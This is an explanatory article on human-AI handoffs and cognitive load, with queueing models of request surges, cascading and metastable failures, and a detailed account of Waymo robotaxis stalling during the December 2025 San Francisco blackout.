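# Handoffs between people and AI when neither side tracks the other's load

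## What are a handoff and cognitive load, for a person and for an AI?

A handoff is the transfer of a decision, a task or control between an AI system and a person. Robotaxis refer decisions to remote staff, autopilots return control of the aircraft to the crew, and software agents (language models that carry out multi-step work on their own) stop to ask their users questions. Each handoff takes some of the person's attention and some of the AI system's capacity, and it can go wrong when neither side keeps track of how much the other has left.

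In an invented example, a dispatcher at a delivery firm is on the phone with a driver whose van has slid into a ditch. An AI agent that reroutes the other vans messages her to ask whether it may move a load of refrigerated medicines to van 12. The agent has no information about the call. She glances at the question, finds it reasonable and types yes. She does not know that the agent's context window, the amount of text a language model can take into account at once, is almost filled by the morning's messages. One of them, from a mechanic, reported that van 12's cooling had failed, but it no longer affects the agent's plan.

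### Four kinds of transfer

In a takeover, a person takes direct control from automation, as when a driver grips the wheel or a programmer stops a coding agent and finishes the work by hand.

In a request for advice, the AI keeps control and asks for a fact or judgement it lacks. In remote assistance for automated vehicles, for example, a distant person advises while the vehicle does the driving. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an office example in which two coding agents have paused and are waiting for the same user to answer their questions. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

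A request for approval comes later in the work, when the AI has chosen an action and needs a yes or a no. *Human Tool* (2026), a framework in which an AI can call on a person much as it calls on software, includes a questionnaire with separate items for whether the AI knows when to ask for the user's help and whether it has requested the user's approval. These requests can put different loads on the person, who has to think about time zones to supply a missing one but can approve a plan without reading it, as the dispatcher more or less did.

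The handoff people most easily overlook is the return of control to the AI. A programmer who repairs two files by hand and then restarts the agent may leave it working from an outdated picture of the code. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) attributes the difficulty of handover to the transfer of situation awareness, the working knowledge of what is going on, from one party to the other. Control can move in an instant, but the incoming party has to get that knowledge from the outgoing party's report or spend time piecing it together. A person's own grasp of a task also fades while interruptions and other tasks occupy them, so the dispatcher may have known about van 12 at seven o'clock and since lost track of it.

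### Load on a person

Cognitive load, or mental workload, is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that current tasks take up. In its simplest form it is a ratio:

load = demand of current tasks ÷ capacity available

This is one of many definitions. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, sorted 68 of them and concluded that the field has no universally accepted one. Many compare demand with capacity, as a difference, a proportion or a ratio. Some add time, because demand changes from moment to moment. Others add the surroundings, because students in a noisy classroom probably carry a higher load than students having the same lesson in a quiet one. Longo and colleagues also noticed that nearly all these definitions leave out the case in which demand exceeds capacity, which is the main concern for handoffs.

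In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), the psychologist Christopher Wickens divides demand into two regions. In one, the person has spare capacity and can handle a surprise. In the other, demand exceeds capacity and performance breaks down. Researchers call the border between the two regions the "red line".

His better-known contribution, multiple resource theory, holds that capacity is not a single pool. Tasks draw on different resources along four dimensions:

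- stage: perceiving and thinking, as against choosing and carrying out an action;
- code: spatial as against verbal material;
- modality: hearing as against sight;
- visual channel: focal vision, which reads text, as against ambient vision, which picks up movement and orientation.

Two tasks disturb each other most when they need the same resources. Wickens gives a rough way to score this. Each task counts 0 if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, and each dimension on which the two tasks overlap adds a point, so the total runs from 0 to 8. Suppose the dispatcher is on a difficult phone call and the agent has an easy question, which gives 3 points for difficulty. A written question brings the total to 5, because both tasks need thought and both use words. A spoken question also competes for her hearing, so it scores 6. For a driver watching the road, a spoken question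 would tend to be better than a written one.

Wickens reports a driving-simulator experiment with nine combinations of road and display, in which a slightly modified version of the scoring formula accounted for 98% of the variance in drivers' responses to hazards and 92% of the variance in their performance on a second task in the car. It predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected their steering at the expense of the other task. Nine conditions are not many, and Wickens limits the model to relative differences between conditions. A designer can use it to predict that text will disturb the dispatcher less than a voice would, but not to determine whether she has room for a question at all.

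Young and Stanton argue in *Attention and automation* that underload can harm performance at least as much as overload does. They suggest that attentional capacity, the denominator in the ratio above, shrinks when demand stays low. If an alarm then suddenly raises demand, the person has less capacity to respond than someone who had been moderately busy. Arousal theory, which Longo and colleagues also review, reaches a similar conclusion but attributes the problem to sleepiness. On either account, a person who has watched a quiet screen for an hour appears free to help the system but may be poorly prepared to do so.

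The shrinking-capacity account is not settled. Young (2021), in *In search of the redline*, raised the possibility that shrinking capacity, and perhaps underload in general, occurs only with automation. That would seriously limit the account as a theory of attention, but it matters much less here because every handoff involves automation.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, describe the same sequence in people who supervise autonomous vehicles and drones. Their attention drifts during routine monitoring, and then a rare hazard abruptly raises the demand on them. The paper's experiment, with 18 participants, was narrower. The simulated vehicle ran by itself for only about ten seconds before the hazards appeared, which is hardly long enough for attention to wander. A vest that signalled the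 position of hazards by vibration raised participants' self-rated awareness above the level with screens alone without raising their self-rated workload, which fits Wickens's point about separate senses. But participants only watched and reported, so the experiment did not include a takeover, and it measured only the human's load.

### Load on an AI

AI load means the demands on an AI system relative to what it can handle. The term implies no experience of effort. It refers to quantities that an engineer can in principle observe:

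- how much of the context window is in use;
- how many tasks or unanswered questions are pending;
- how much of a time or computing budget remains;
- how close a control is to its limit, as when a lane-keeping system already applies nearly all the steering force it may use.

These can't be measured in a common unit. A car with computing power to spare can be at its steering limit in a tight bend, and an agent with hours left in its time budget can have a full context window.

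The closest comparison between people and AI concerns the context window. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) compares human working memory to a language model's "attention budget" and treats a demand beyond that budget as cognitive overload. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) describes context saturation, in which irrelevant text obscures relevant information, and argues that enough of it makes reasoning collapse even when the crucial fact is in the best possible position. Newer models have replaced those of 2025, so the threshold has probably changed.

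*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) instead describes the context window as working memory with no capacity ceiling, limited only by computing power. This view has some merit over a span of years, as engineers build larger windows, but it isn't relevant to a handoff. The agent rerouting vans this morning has a window of fixed size, and if context saturation is real, its reasoning may degrade well before that window is full.

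AI load also differs from uncertainty. The coding agent that lacks a time zone is uncertain even though its context window may be nearly empty, while the van agent is heavily loaded but certain about van 12. The model that Wang and colleagues built tracks the two separately. For each agent, one variable counts failed searches for a missing fact (each failure makes another search less likely to succeed), and another counts the work the agent can still do without that fact. Two agents with equally poor chances of finding the fact may do best to ask at different times, because an agent with other work can send its question early and keep working while it waits.

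Load is also different from difficulty. Longo and colleagues distinguish complexity, which belongs to the task, from difficulty, which the person performing it perceives. Either can be high while load is low. A hard proof may take up little of an AI's context window, while a thousand trivial delivery messages can fill it.

The analogy with people fails in several places. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* explains that ISO 10075-1, an international standard on mental workload, distinguishes mental stress, the sum of outside influences on a person's mind, from mental strain, their immediate effect on that particular person. AI load resembles stress set against a capacity, but it has no established counterpart to strain. People under strain often notice it and slow down or complain, whereas an agent near its limit can go on producing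 fluent text. Underload does not carry over either, because waiting does not make a model drowsy. An operator can also clear an agent's context window or start a second copy, and neither is possible for the dispatcher, though clearing the window would delete the mechanic's message too.

### Who tracks whose load

Tracking the other side's load means having current information about it and acting on that information. Each side may or may not do this, so there are four combinations.

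| Who tracks the other's load | What follows in the dispatcher's case |
|---|---|
| Both | The agent holds its question until the call ends, and she checks its record of the vans before she approves the plan. |
| The AI only | The question arrives at a good moment, and she calmly approves a plan that rests on a saturated context window. |
| The person only | She knows that the plan needs checking, but the question arrives in the middle of the call, so either the driver or the medicines must wait. |
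| Neither | She gives a hurried yes to a faulty plan. |

When both sides track each other's load, the dispatcher has the extra task of watching the agent. Tracking by the AI alone has a less obvious drawback, since an agent that interrupts rarely and at convenient moments gives its user little reason to check on it. This is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental result.

Some workplaces already manage human load in limited ways. Wang and colleagues mention customer-service agents at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which pass cases to staff based on thresholds that the company can adjust when staffing is tight. This tracks human load only coarsely, because a headcount is a poor measure of how busy any one employee is. Wang and colleagues also cite an internal study at Anthropic in which employees have to protect their own attention by managing competing requests from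 agents and building tools to sort them.

Their own model simplifies the human side further by assuming that the person is available in each period with a fixed probability, answers at most one question and always answers correctly. It can represent a dispatcher who is too busy to reply, but not one who replies badly because she is busy, which was the failure in the snow. Whether anyone can measure either side's load well enough to act on it is a separate problem.

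### What makes a cascade

A cascade is a chain in which one failed or delayed handoff makes further failures more likely or more serious. The idea comes from engineering. *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis* (2008), by an IEEE task force on blackouts, defines cascading failure as a sequence of dependent failures that progressively weakens the power system, and it counts software, procedures and people as parts of that system. Both an overloaded power line and an operator who fails to act for lack of situation awareness can be links in the chain. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter for engineers who run online services, describes the same pattern in computing. When one server fails from overload, its work moves to the remaining servers, and each of those becomes more likely to fail.

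In the dispatcher's case, the medicines spoil, pharmacies ring to complain, and the calls leave the dispatcher less attention for the agent's next question. Overload can also lead to misplaced trust. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that explanations meant to make an AI's output clearer can add to a person's burden and so make that person more likely to accept the output unchecked. Their paper synthesizes earlier literature and has no new data on how often this happens.

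Snow can overload every dispatcher in a city and fill every AI agent's context window on the same morning. Fifty handoffs may then fail without any of them having affected another. Engineers call these common-cause failures, as distinct from cascading failures, in which one failure leads to another. Xie, Lundteigen and Liu note in *Common cause failures and cascading failures in technical systems* that both types can disable several components at the same time or within a short interval, so a cluster of failures in a log isn't enough to tell which type occurred. If a later handoff would still have failed had the earlier one gone well, the snow is enough to explain it.

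According to *Safety barriers against common cause failure and cascading failure*, removing what couples the components protects against a common cause, while interrupting the path along which failure spreads protects against a cascade. The delivery firm could guard against snow with a second dispatch office in another region. It would need a different measure against the cascade, such as a rule that the agent suspends a shipment of medicines whenever nobody has time to check the van. The firm may need both, since snow can start a cascade that continues after the roads are clear.

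## How does one failed handoff cause the next?

Failed handoffs can outlast the storm or power cut that started them, because late answers create new requests for help. In an invented example, forty remote assistants advise a fleet of 2,400 robotaxis. On an ordinary afternoon, each car sends a request about once an hour, often because a parked van blocks its lane, and an assistant usually answers at once. Then a power cut knocks out the traffic lights, as one did in San Francisco, and cars all over the city stop at junctions and send requests within minutes of each other.

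The assistants can't answer every request, so some cars wait where they stopped, blocking a junction or a tram line. Other robotaxis get stuck behind them and send their own requests, passengers press the help button, and a car that has waited too long may repeat its request. The assistants also get slower, because they have to work out what has changed around a car that stopped ten minutes ago before they can advise it. Or they hurry, and one of them approves a turn into a street that the fire brigade has just closed, so the same car soon needs help again. The extra requests lengthen the wait for every car behind them in the queue.

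Software agents can produce the same loop on a smaller scale. If a shared database fails, ten coding agents may each send one programmer a question. If she answers the first one hastily, that agent may start work that she later has to undo.

### Why waits climb near full capacity

Utilisation is the work arriving per unit of time divided by the work staff can complete in that time. If each assistant answers a request in 30 seconds, forty assistants can complete 80 requests a minute. The fleet ordinarily sends 40 requests a minute, so their utilisation is 50%.

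It may seem that no car should wait as long as utilisation stays below 100%. But requests come at irregular intervals, and an assistant can't save an idle minute for later. When several requests arrive together, only the team's spare capacity can reduce the queue they form. At 90% utilisation the spare capacity is a tenth of the total and at 95% it is a twentieth, so the same bunch of requests takes twice as long to clear, and another bunch is more likely to arrive in the meantime. For one assistant, with randomly timed requests and randomly varying answering times, the standard formula is:

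average wait = average answering time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With 30-second answers, the average wait for a single assistant is 30 seconds at 50% utilisation, 4.5 minutes at 90% and 49.5 minutes at 99%. Waits are much shorter with forty assistants sharing one queue, because one is usually free. The corresponding formula for a team gives an average wait of about 3 seconds at 90% and 10 seconds at 95%, but more than a minute at 99%. A large team therefore gets less warning than a single assistant, because its waits stay negligible until it has almost no capacity left.

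Both formulas assume that requests arrive independently. If they did, an average of 40 requests a minute would usually mean somewhere between 30 and 50 in any given minute, and almost never 80, so a planner could reasonably conclude that 40 assistants were more than enough. But a power cut that makes every car send one request within the same 15 minutes raises demand to 160 a minute during that time. The daily average rises only from 40 to about 41, so a manager who looks at daily averages would hardly notice. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) describes the stress that batches of simultaneous requests put on a service as "dangerous and deceptive".

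A fixed ratio of cars to assistants has the same weakness. MITRE's *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (2025) lists staffing ratios and operational resilience as separate elements in the design of operations centres for automated vehicles. Separating them makes sense because a centre could always meet its ratio and still fail in a power cut.

The rules that tell an AI when to involve a person can also accidentally cause many requests to arrive at once. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that autonomous systems should require human authorisation when warning signals stay high, and that designers should weigh the reviewers' workload when setting the thresholds. But if a thousand cars share one threshold, a single disturbance can push them all past it in the same minute. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure this effect, but it describes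 a similar one in hospitals, where a small shift in arrivals can push a ward past the point where queues grow rapidly and errors spread to other units.

### An illustrative queue

These figures are illustrative. During the power cut, 160 requests arrive each minute and the assistants answer 80, so after 15 minutes 1,200 are waiting. Demand then falls back to 40 a minute. That leaves 40 answers a minute for the backlog, which clears in 30 minutes. So far this is a common-cause failure, because the power cut caused every request and no request caused another.

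Now suppose that each request made during the disruption promptly causes 0.4 more on average, and that the disruption lasts until the backlog is gone. Those requests cause others in turn, so each original request produces 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67 requests in all, including itself. Demand rises from 160 to about 267 requests a minute, and 2,800 requests are waiting when the lights come back on.

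The backlog has a little more than doubled, but it now takes 210 minutes to clear, seven times as long as before. While the queue lasts, the usual 40 ordinary requests a minute also become about 67, which leaves the assistants only 13 answers a minute for the backlog.

| Further requests caused by each request | Demand during the power cut (per minute) | Waiting after 15 minutes | Demand afterwards (per minute) | Time to clear |
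|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 1,200 | 40 | 30 minutes |
| 0.2 | 200 | 1,800 | 50 | 60 minutes |
| 0.4 | 267 | 2,800 | 67 | 210 minutes |
| 0.45 | 291 | 3,164 | 73 | 435 minutes |
| 0.5 | 320 | 3,600 | 80 | never |

If each request causes 0.5 others on average, ordinary demand doubles to 80 a minute, the most the assistants can handle. The 3,600 waiting requests then never clear, even though the traffic lights are working again. The backlog clears only if each request causes, on average, fewer further requests than 1 minus the ordinary utilisation. A company that cut the team to 25 people would run it at 80% on ordinary days, apparently without trouble, but the team could no longer clear a backlog once each request caused 0.2 others.

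If half the cars could cross a dark junction without advice, demand would fall to 80 requests a minute, equal to capacity. No backlog would build up, and if waiting is what causes further requests, there would be none of those either. Chance variation would still produce a short queue at exactly 80 a minute, so a careful operator would want some margin. Without this change, the company would need eighty assistants for that quarter of an hour.

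An operator needs to know whether the extra requests come from slow answers or from the dark junctions themselves. If each request caused 0.4 others even when an assistant answered it immediately, halving the original requests would still leave 800 waiting, and they would take an hour to clear.

This arithmetic also holds only if the assistants stay as fast and accurate as before. If catching up on old cases adds ten seconds to each answer, the team's capacity drops from 80 to 60 requests a minute. With 0.4 further requests per request, the ordinary demand of 67 a minute exceeds that capacity, and a backlog that would have cleared in 210 minutes keeps growing. Even at the full 80 answers a minute, if one answer in ten is wrong and the car has to ask again, 8 requests come back each minute. With follow-ups, demand becomes (40 + 8) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 80 a minute, which uses all the team's capacity,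 so the backlog never clears.

### How many robots can one person run?

Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can run effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* calculates it from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is usually the time the person needs to get the robot going again.

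fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is ten. Each robot takes up a tenth of the person's time, so ten robots take up all of it. The formula therefore assumes 100% utilisation. That could work if the robots needed help in strict rotation, but when requests come at random times, waits at that level grow without limit.

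Olsen and Goodrich recognise that neglect time (how long a robot can run without attention) and the effort of directing it aren't independent. Effort rises with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one is doing. A more capable robot may run alone for longer but need instructions that take so long to write that the person gains nothing. Designers can also raise neglect time by slowing the robot down, which increases its fan-out (the number of such robots one person can manage) but means it gets less done.

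The formula has no term for waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added one:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the robots in the example wait two minutes on average before the person attends to them, fan-out falls from ten to 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1 = 4. A robot may be waiting in a queue behind others, or the person may not have noticed that it needs help.

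Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with twelve people, who each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Seven events required a new plan in the easier session and thirteen in the harder one. Drones waited 35 seconds on average in a queue and 264 seconds when the operator had overlooked the problem. The researchers inferred that an operator had overlooked a problem when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else. These waits made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Once the researchers included waiting time, the number of drones they predicted one person could supervise fell by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four decision aids the person used. Only three people used each aid, so these percentages are rough.

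One aid highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule. The operators who had it became absorbed in preventing future bottlenecks and neglected drones that already had problems. Some of the suggestions removed one bottleneck and created another. In the harder session, drones waited significantly longer in queues with this aid than with the most automated one, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. So an aid can add to a person's current workload even when it accounts for their future workload.

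The experiment supports the claim that busy people leave machines waiting, but it is weaker evidence for the other parts of the loop. The researchers fixed the number of replanning events in advance, so they could not observe how many new events a late response would cause. They timed responses but did not compare error rates, so the claim that hurried people answer wrongly remains an inference from Wickens's account of performance beyond the red line. They also did not measure how close the drones' software was to its limits.

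Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. If that held for the forty assistants, their practical limit would be 56 requests a minute instead of 80. If each request led to an average of 0.4 more, they would be fully busy for 225 minutes, during the power cut and while they cleared the backlog afterwards. It's hard to believe they would still answer each request in 30 seconds by the end.

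### Failures that continue after their cause has gone

Computer engineers call this pattern metastable failure, in which a system stays in a degraded state after the disturbance that caused it has ended. Bronson and colleagues set out a framework for such failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). Retries are a common cause. When a program gets no reply from a busy server, it sends its request again, which adds to the server's load.

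Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a case very close to the queue above. Their server could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Clients gave up on a request after five seconds and retried up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The server recovered when its queue was limited to 35 requests, but with a limit of 150 it was still stuck half an hour later, when the simulation ended.

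The reason is how long the clients would wait. A queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear. By then the clients have abandoned their requests and sent new ones, so the server spends its time answering abandoned requests. A queue of 35 takes only three and a half seconds. In the researchers' mathematical model, the tipping point was about 40 queued requests with at least 30 more due for a retry. An emulation on real cloud infrastructure reproduced the failure, although the share of retries after the surge was 20% higher than in the simulation.

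Requests to people can go out of date too. With 2,800 cars in the queue, a new request waits about 35 minutes, and by then a question about whether to pass a stopped lorry is useless. If the car then sends another question about its new surroundings, the assistants can work without a pause and still get hardly any cars moving. The illustrative queue counts every answer as useful, so it overstates how many cars the assistants help.

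Keeping a queue short is harder with cars than with servers. A server can reject a request with almost no harm, and the program that sent it can try later. A car that gets no advice still occupies the junction, so turning requests away helps only if the car has a safe fallback, such as pulling over.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports and attributed at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failures. This is good evidence that automatic retries can keep a failure going, and the AI side of a handoff may well retry automatically. It is weaker evidence about the people who answer. In a blog post, Brooker (2021) objected that the 2021 paper overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew about such problems. If he is right,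 the comparison with handoffs is more plausible, since people do much of the work in health care.

### What the queue leaves out

The simple model has no limit on the number of requests, but the fleet has only 2,400 cars. A backlog of 2,800 is possible only if some cars have more than one request open or if passengers and police also send requests. A stationary car can't cause new problems indefinitely, so a real backlog would probably level off instead of growing forever as it does in the model. Some requests would also no longer need help once the lights came back on.

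The model also treats all requests as equal. A car on a tram line and a car in an empty car park each count as one request and take 30 seconds. The total could stay at 1,200 while the danger varied greatly with which cars the assistants helped first. Load shedding, in which staff deliberately drop or delay minor requests, would make no sense in this model because it has no priorities.

The model also omits AI load, since it counts a car's requests but not how close the car is to its own limits. A software agent that carries on with other work while it waits may fill its context window with provisional results, leaving it less able to use a late answer. This is an inference. Isaacs and colleagues studied machines waiting for another machine, and Cummings and Mitchell studied machines waiting for a person, but neither study measured load on both sides of a handoff.

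The example also simplifies the timing by having follow-up requests arrive promptly and at a constant rate. In practice, a blocked junction may take twenty minutes to trap other cars, and a second wave of requests could arrive just after the manager has sent the extra staff home. The 0.4 is not a measured value either. An operator could estimate the real value by tracing each request in the logs to its cause. Counting requests wouldn't be enough, because the count would also include cars that the power cut stopped directly.

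The most serious omission may be that real teams can add people and change how they work. A manager could call in ten assistants to join the forty, which would raise capacity to 100 requests a minute and clear the supposedly permanent backlog of 3,600 in three hours. Or an assistant might notice that twenty cars are waiting at the same junction and give them all the same answer, instead of answering one request at a time.

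David Woods, an engineer who studies how organisations cope with surprises, calls this ability graceful extensibility. He defines it in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016) as a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprising events challenge its limits. Its opposite is brittleness, a rapid collapse of performance once events push the system past those limits. One of his examples is emergency departments, where staff reorganise their work as patient numbers rise, in the extreme case after a mass-casualty disaster.

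Woods calls a system saturated when current demands have used up its ability to respond. He recommends monitoring the risk of saturation, which compares remaining capacity with what present and coming events will require. This risk can change while utilisation stays the same. Forty assistants at 50% utilisation are at much greater risk of saturation an hour before a hurricane than on a calm afternoon.

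Woods describes three ways in which adaptation fails. In decompensation, a system runs out of ways to respond as disturbances cascade, and it falls further behind events. A simple queue can represent this failure but not the other two. In the second, groups work at cross-purposes. Remote assistants might tell cars to stay put while another team, trying to help stranded passengers, sends more cars into the same streets, even though each team is doing its own job well. The third is getting stuck in outdated approaches, as when assistants keep answering one car at a time because that has always worked.

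The theory rests largely on case studies, and it doesn't give fleet operators a number for deciding how many assistants are enough. It's also easy to call a team brittle after it has collapsed. But Woods gives a reason to distrust a good record. Systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, because staff anticipate bottlenecks and quietly work around them. Managers who see only the smooth result may then cut the spare time that made those workarounds possible.

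## What happened when robotaxi fleets needed human help all at once?

The best-documented case of a robotaxi fleet needing help all at once is the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, and hundreds of robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, encountered dark traffic lights. Most of what is known comes from Waymo and the city, which opposed each other in a proceeding before the California Public Utilities Commission. The city wanted stricter emergency planning, and Waymo argued that the event called for no new rules there.

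Waymo's cars are designed to treat a junction where the traffic lights are out as a four-way stop. Waymo (2026) told the commission that in some cases a car first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for an answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the week of the blackout, explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution when its service was new.

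### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

PG&E put the start of the outage at 1:09 pm, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, though Waymo detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon. Waymo reported no notable trouble at junctions in the first few hours, but the fire department had trouble sooner. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed for itself and the emergency services, the first crew to reach the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic at 2:20 pm. Firefighters had to move it to make room for other units.

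At about 3 pm Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. Around the same time, the city's 911 dispatchers started calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. At 4 pm the company told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city.

Then, at about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited for replies at junctions where the lights were out, adding to the congestion. Waymo hasn't explained why the surge came so long after the lights failed. The sun set just before five that day, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the cars to judge, but that is a guess.

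At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent an ambulance to a call near Natoma and 7th Streets, but a stopped Waymo blocked its way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32, dispatchers sent firefighters to a burning building near Grant Avenue and messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked a later unit. A dispatcher who called about that car was still on hold at 5:53.

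By then Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the same car. The Chronicle obtained their messages, which appear in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm, but the city received the most reports of stuck robotaxis between 6 and 8 pm. At 8:24 pm Mawakana told the mayor that every location he had reported was clear and all cars had pulled over or were on their way back to base.

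Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. This tied up dispatchers on a busy day, when the city's 911 operators answered 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785. The great majority of those calls had nothing to do with robotaxis.

### Did 1,500 cars stop?

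More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) also gives a figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

Waymo reported 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and said 829 of its cars drove there during those hours, an average of nearly two stops per car. Press reports such as Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, put the company's entire Bay Area fleet at more than 800. A Waymo spokesperson gave the local news site The Voice of San Francisco a similar figure for the cars in the outage zone.

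The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objected that some of these stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and that only an expert's review of each one could establish whether the car had needed help. So the number of cars that stood still because they hadn't received an answer is unknown, but it can't exceed 829 and may be far lower.

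More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the rest, although some had already parked out of the way. Counts of these retrievals range from 62 to 64, but the city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car, while Waymo knew of only two. The 96% figure is also a limited measure, because it counts a car that drives on after 40 minutes the same as one that drives on after two. Waymo did not release the duration or location of the stops, and the city has asked for both.

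Waymo also reported that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but it did not say how many of those crossings involved a request for confirmation. The figure presumably includes cars that waited a long time for confirmation before crossing. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because many of the stops happened elsewhere.

The city itself counted 42 separate incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. This is certainly an undercount, because transit staff were too busy to log everything they reported by radio or phone.

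### What the cars and the staff had to go on

Waymo's remote assistants answer specific questions that a car sends, and the car may reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They do not watch the cars continuously, so an assistant learns that a car is in difficulty only when its request arrives. The table's middle column gives what Waymo, the city or outside observers reported, and the right-hand column gives what this suggests about the information each side had on the other's load.

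| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Signals go dark | Cars treated junctions as four-way stops. Only afterwards did Waymo add a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. | Each car handled its junction as an isolated case, with no information that hundreds of others faced the same problem. |
| Requests surge | Cars asked for confirmation and waited for it. | Cars applied the same rule for asking however long the queue was. Assistants could not see which cars were about to ask. |
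| Backlog grows | Answers took longer than usual. Waymo later added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. | Managers may have recognised the surge late. |
| Cars stand in the road | Waiting cars added to congestion, and some robotaxis blocked others. | Some stops caused further stops and requests, but nobody outside Waymo can tell how many. |
| Dispatchers call for help | Callers waited on hold for up to 53 minutes. | Dispatchers had no information about Waymo's backlog, and Waymo could not tell which caller had an ambulance waiting. |
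| Service stops | Waymo let trips in progress continue and sent cars back to depots in waves. | New demand fell, but cars on their way back still had dark junctions to cross. |

None of these sources measures load on either side. Waymo presumably has logs of how many requests were open at each moment and how busy each assistant was, but it hasn't published them.

Whether this was a cascade depends mainly on whether stopped robotaxis caused more stops. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from that evening. He speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could create "spiraling delays" worse than a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo's list of possible reasons for the 1,593 stops includes congestion from the outage and yielding behind another stationary vehicle.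 So the kind of loop described in the previous section probably existed, but a blackout would have jammed the streets even without robotaxis, and the public figures don't separate the two effects.

There is better evidence for a second link, between the surge in requests from cars and the slow answers on Waymo's first-responder hotline. SFCTA reported that Waymo blamed the surge for the slow answers at the hearing. Overload in one queue had spread to the other, and from there to dispatchers and firefighters who had emergencies to deal with. The surge doesn't explain the car that blocked the substation at 2:20 pm, because by Waymo's timeline it began more than two hours later.

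### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

On 17 February 2026, Waymo disclosed that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The 70 include the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and emergency services. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the assistants work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and only the response team, based in the United States, can move a stopped car.

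This ratio dates from eight weeks after the blackout and describes a typical moment, so it doesn't show how many assistants were available per car during the emergency that Saturday evening. The fleet was smaller in December, at more than 2,500 cars. The assistants also serve other cities, so nobody outside the company can tell how many were free for San Francisco. The full workforce is larger than 70, contrary to what some reports of the hearing implied, because a service that runs day and night needs several shifts.

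Even with an exact headcount for 5 pm, we would know little about the workload without the number of requests and the time each one took. If all 70 people had been free to help in San Francisco, they could have handled 140 requests a minute at 30 seconds each, but only about 23 a minute at three minutes each. Both answering times are invented because Waymo hasn't published actual ones.

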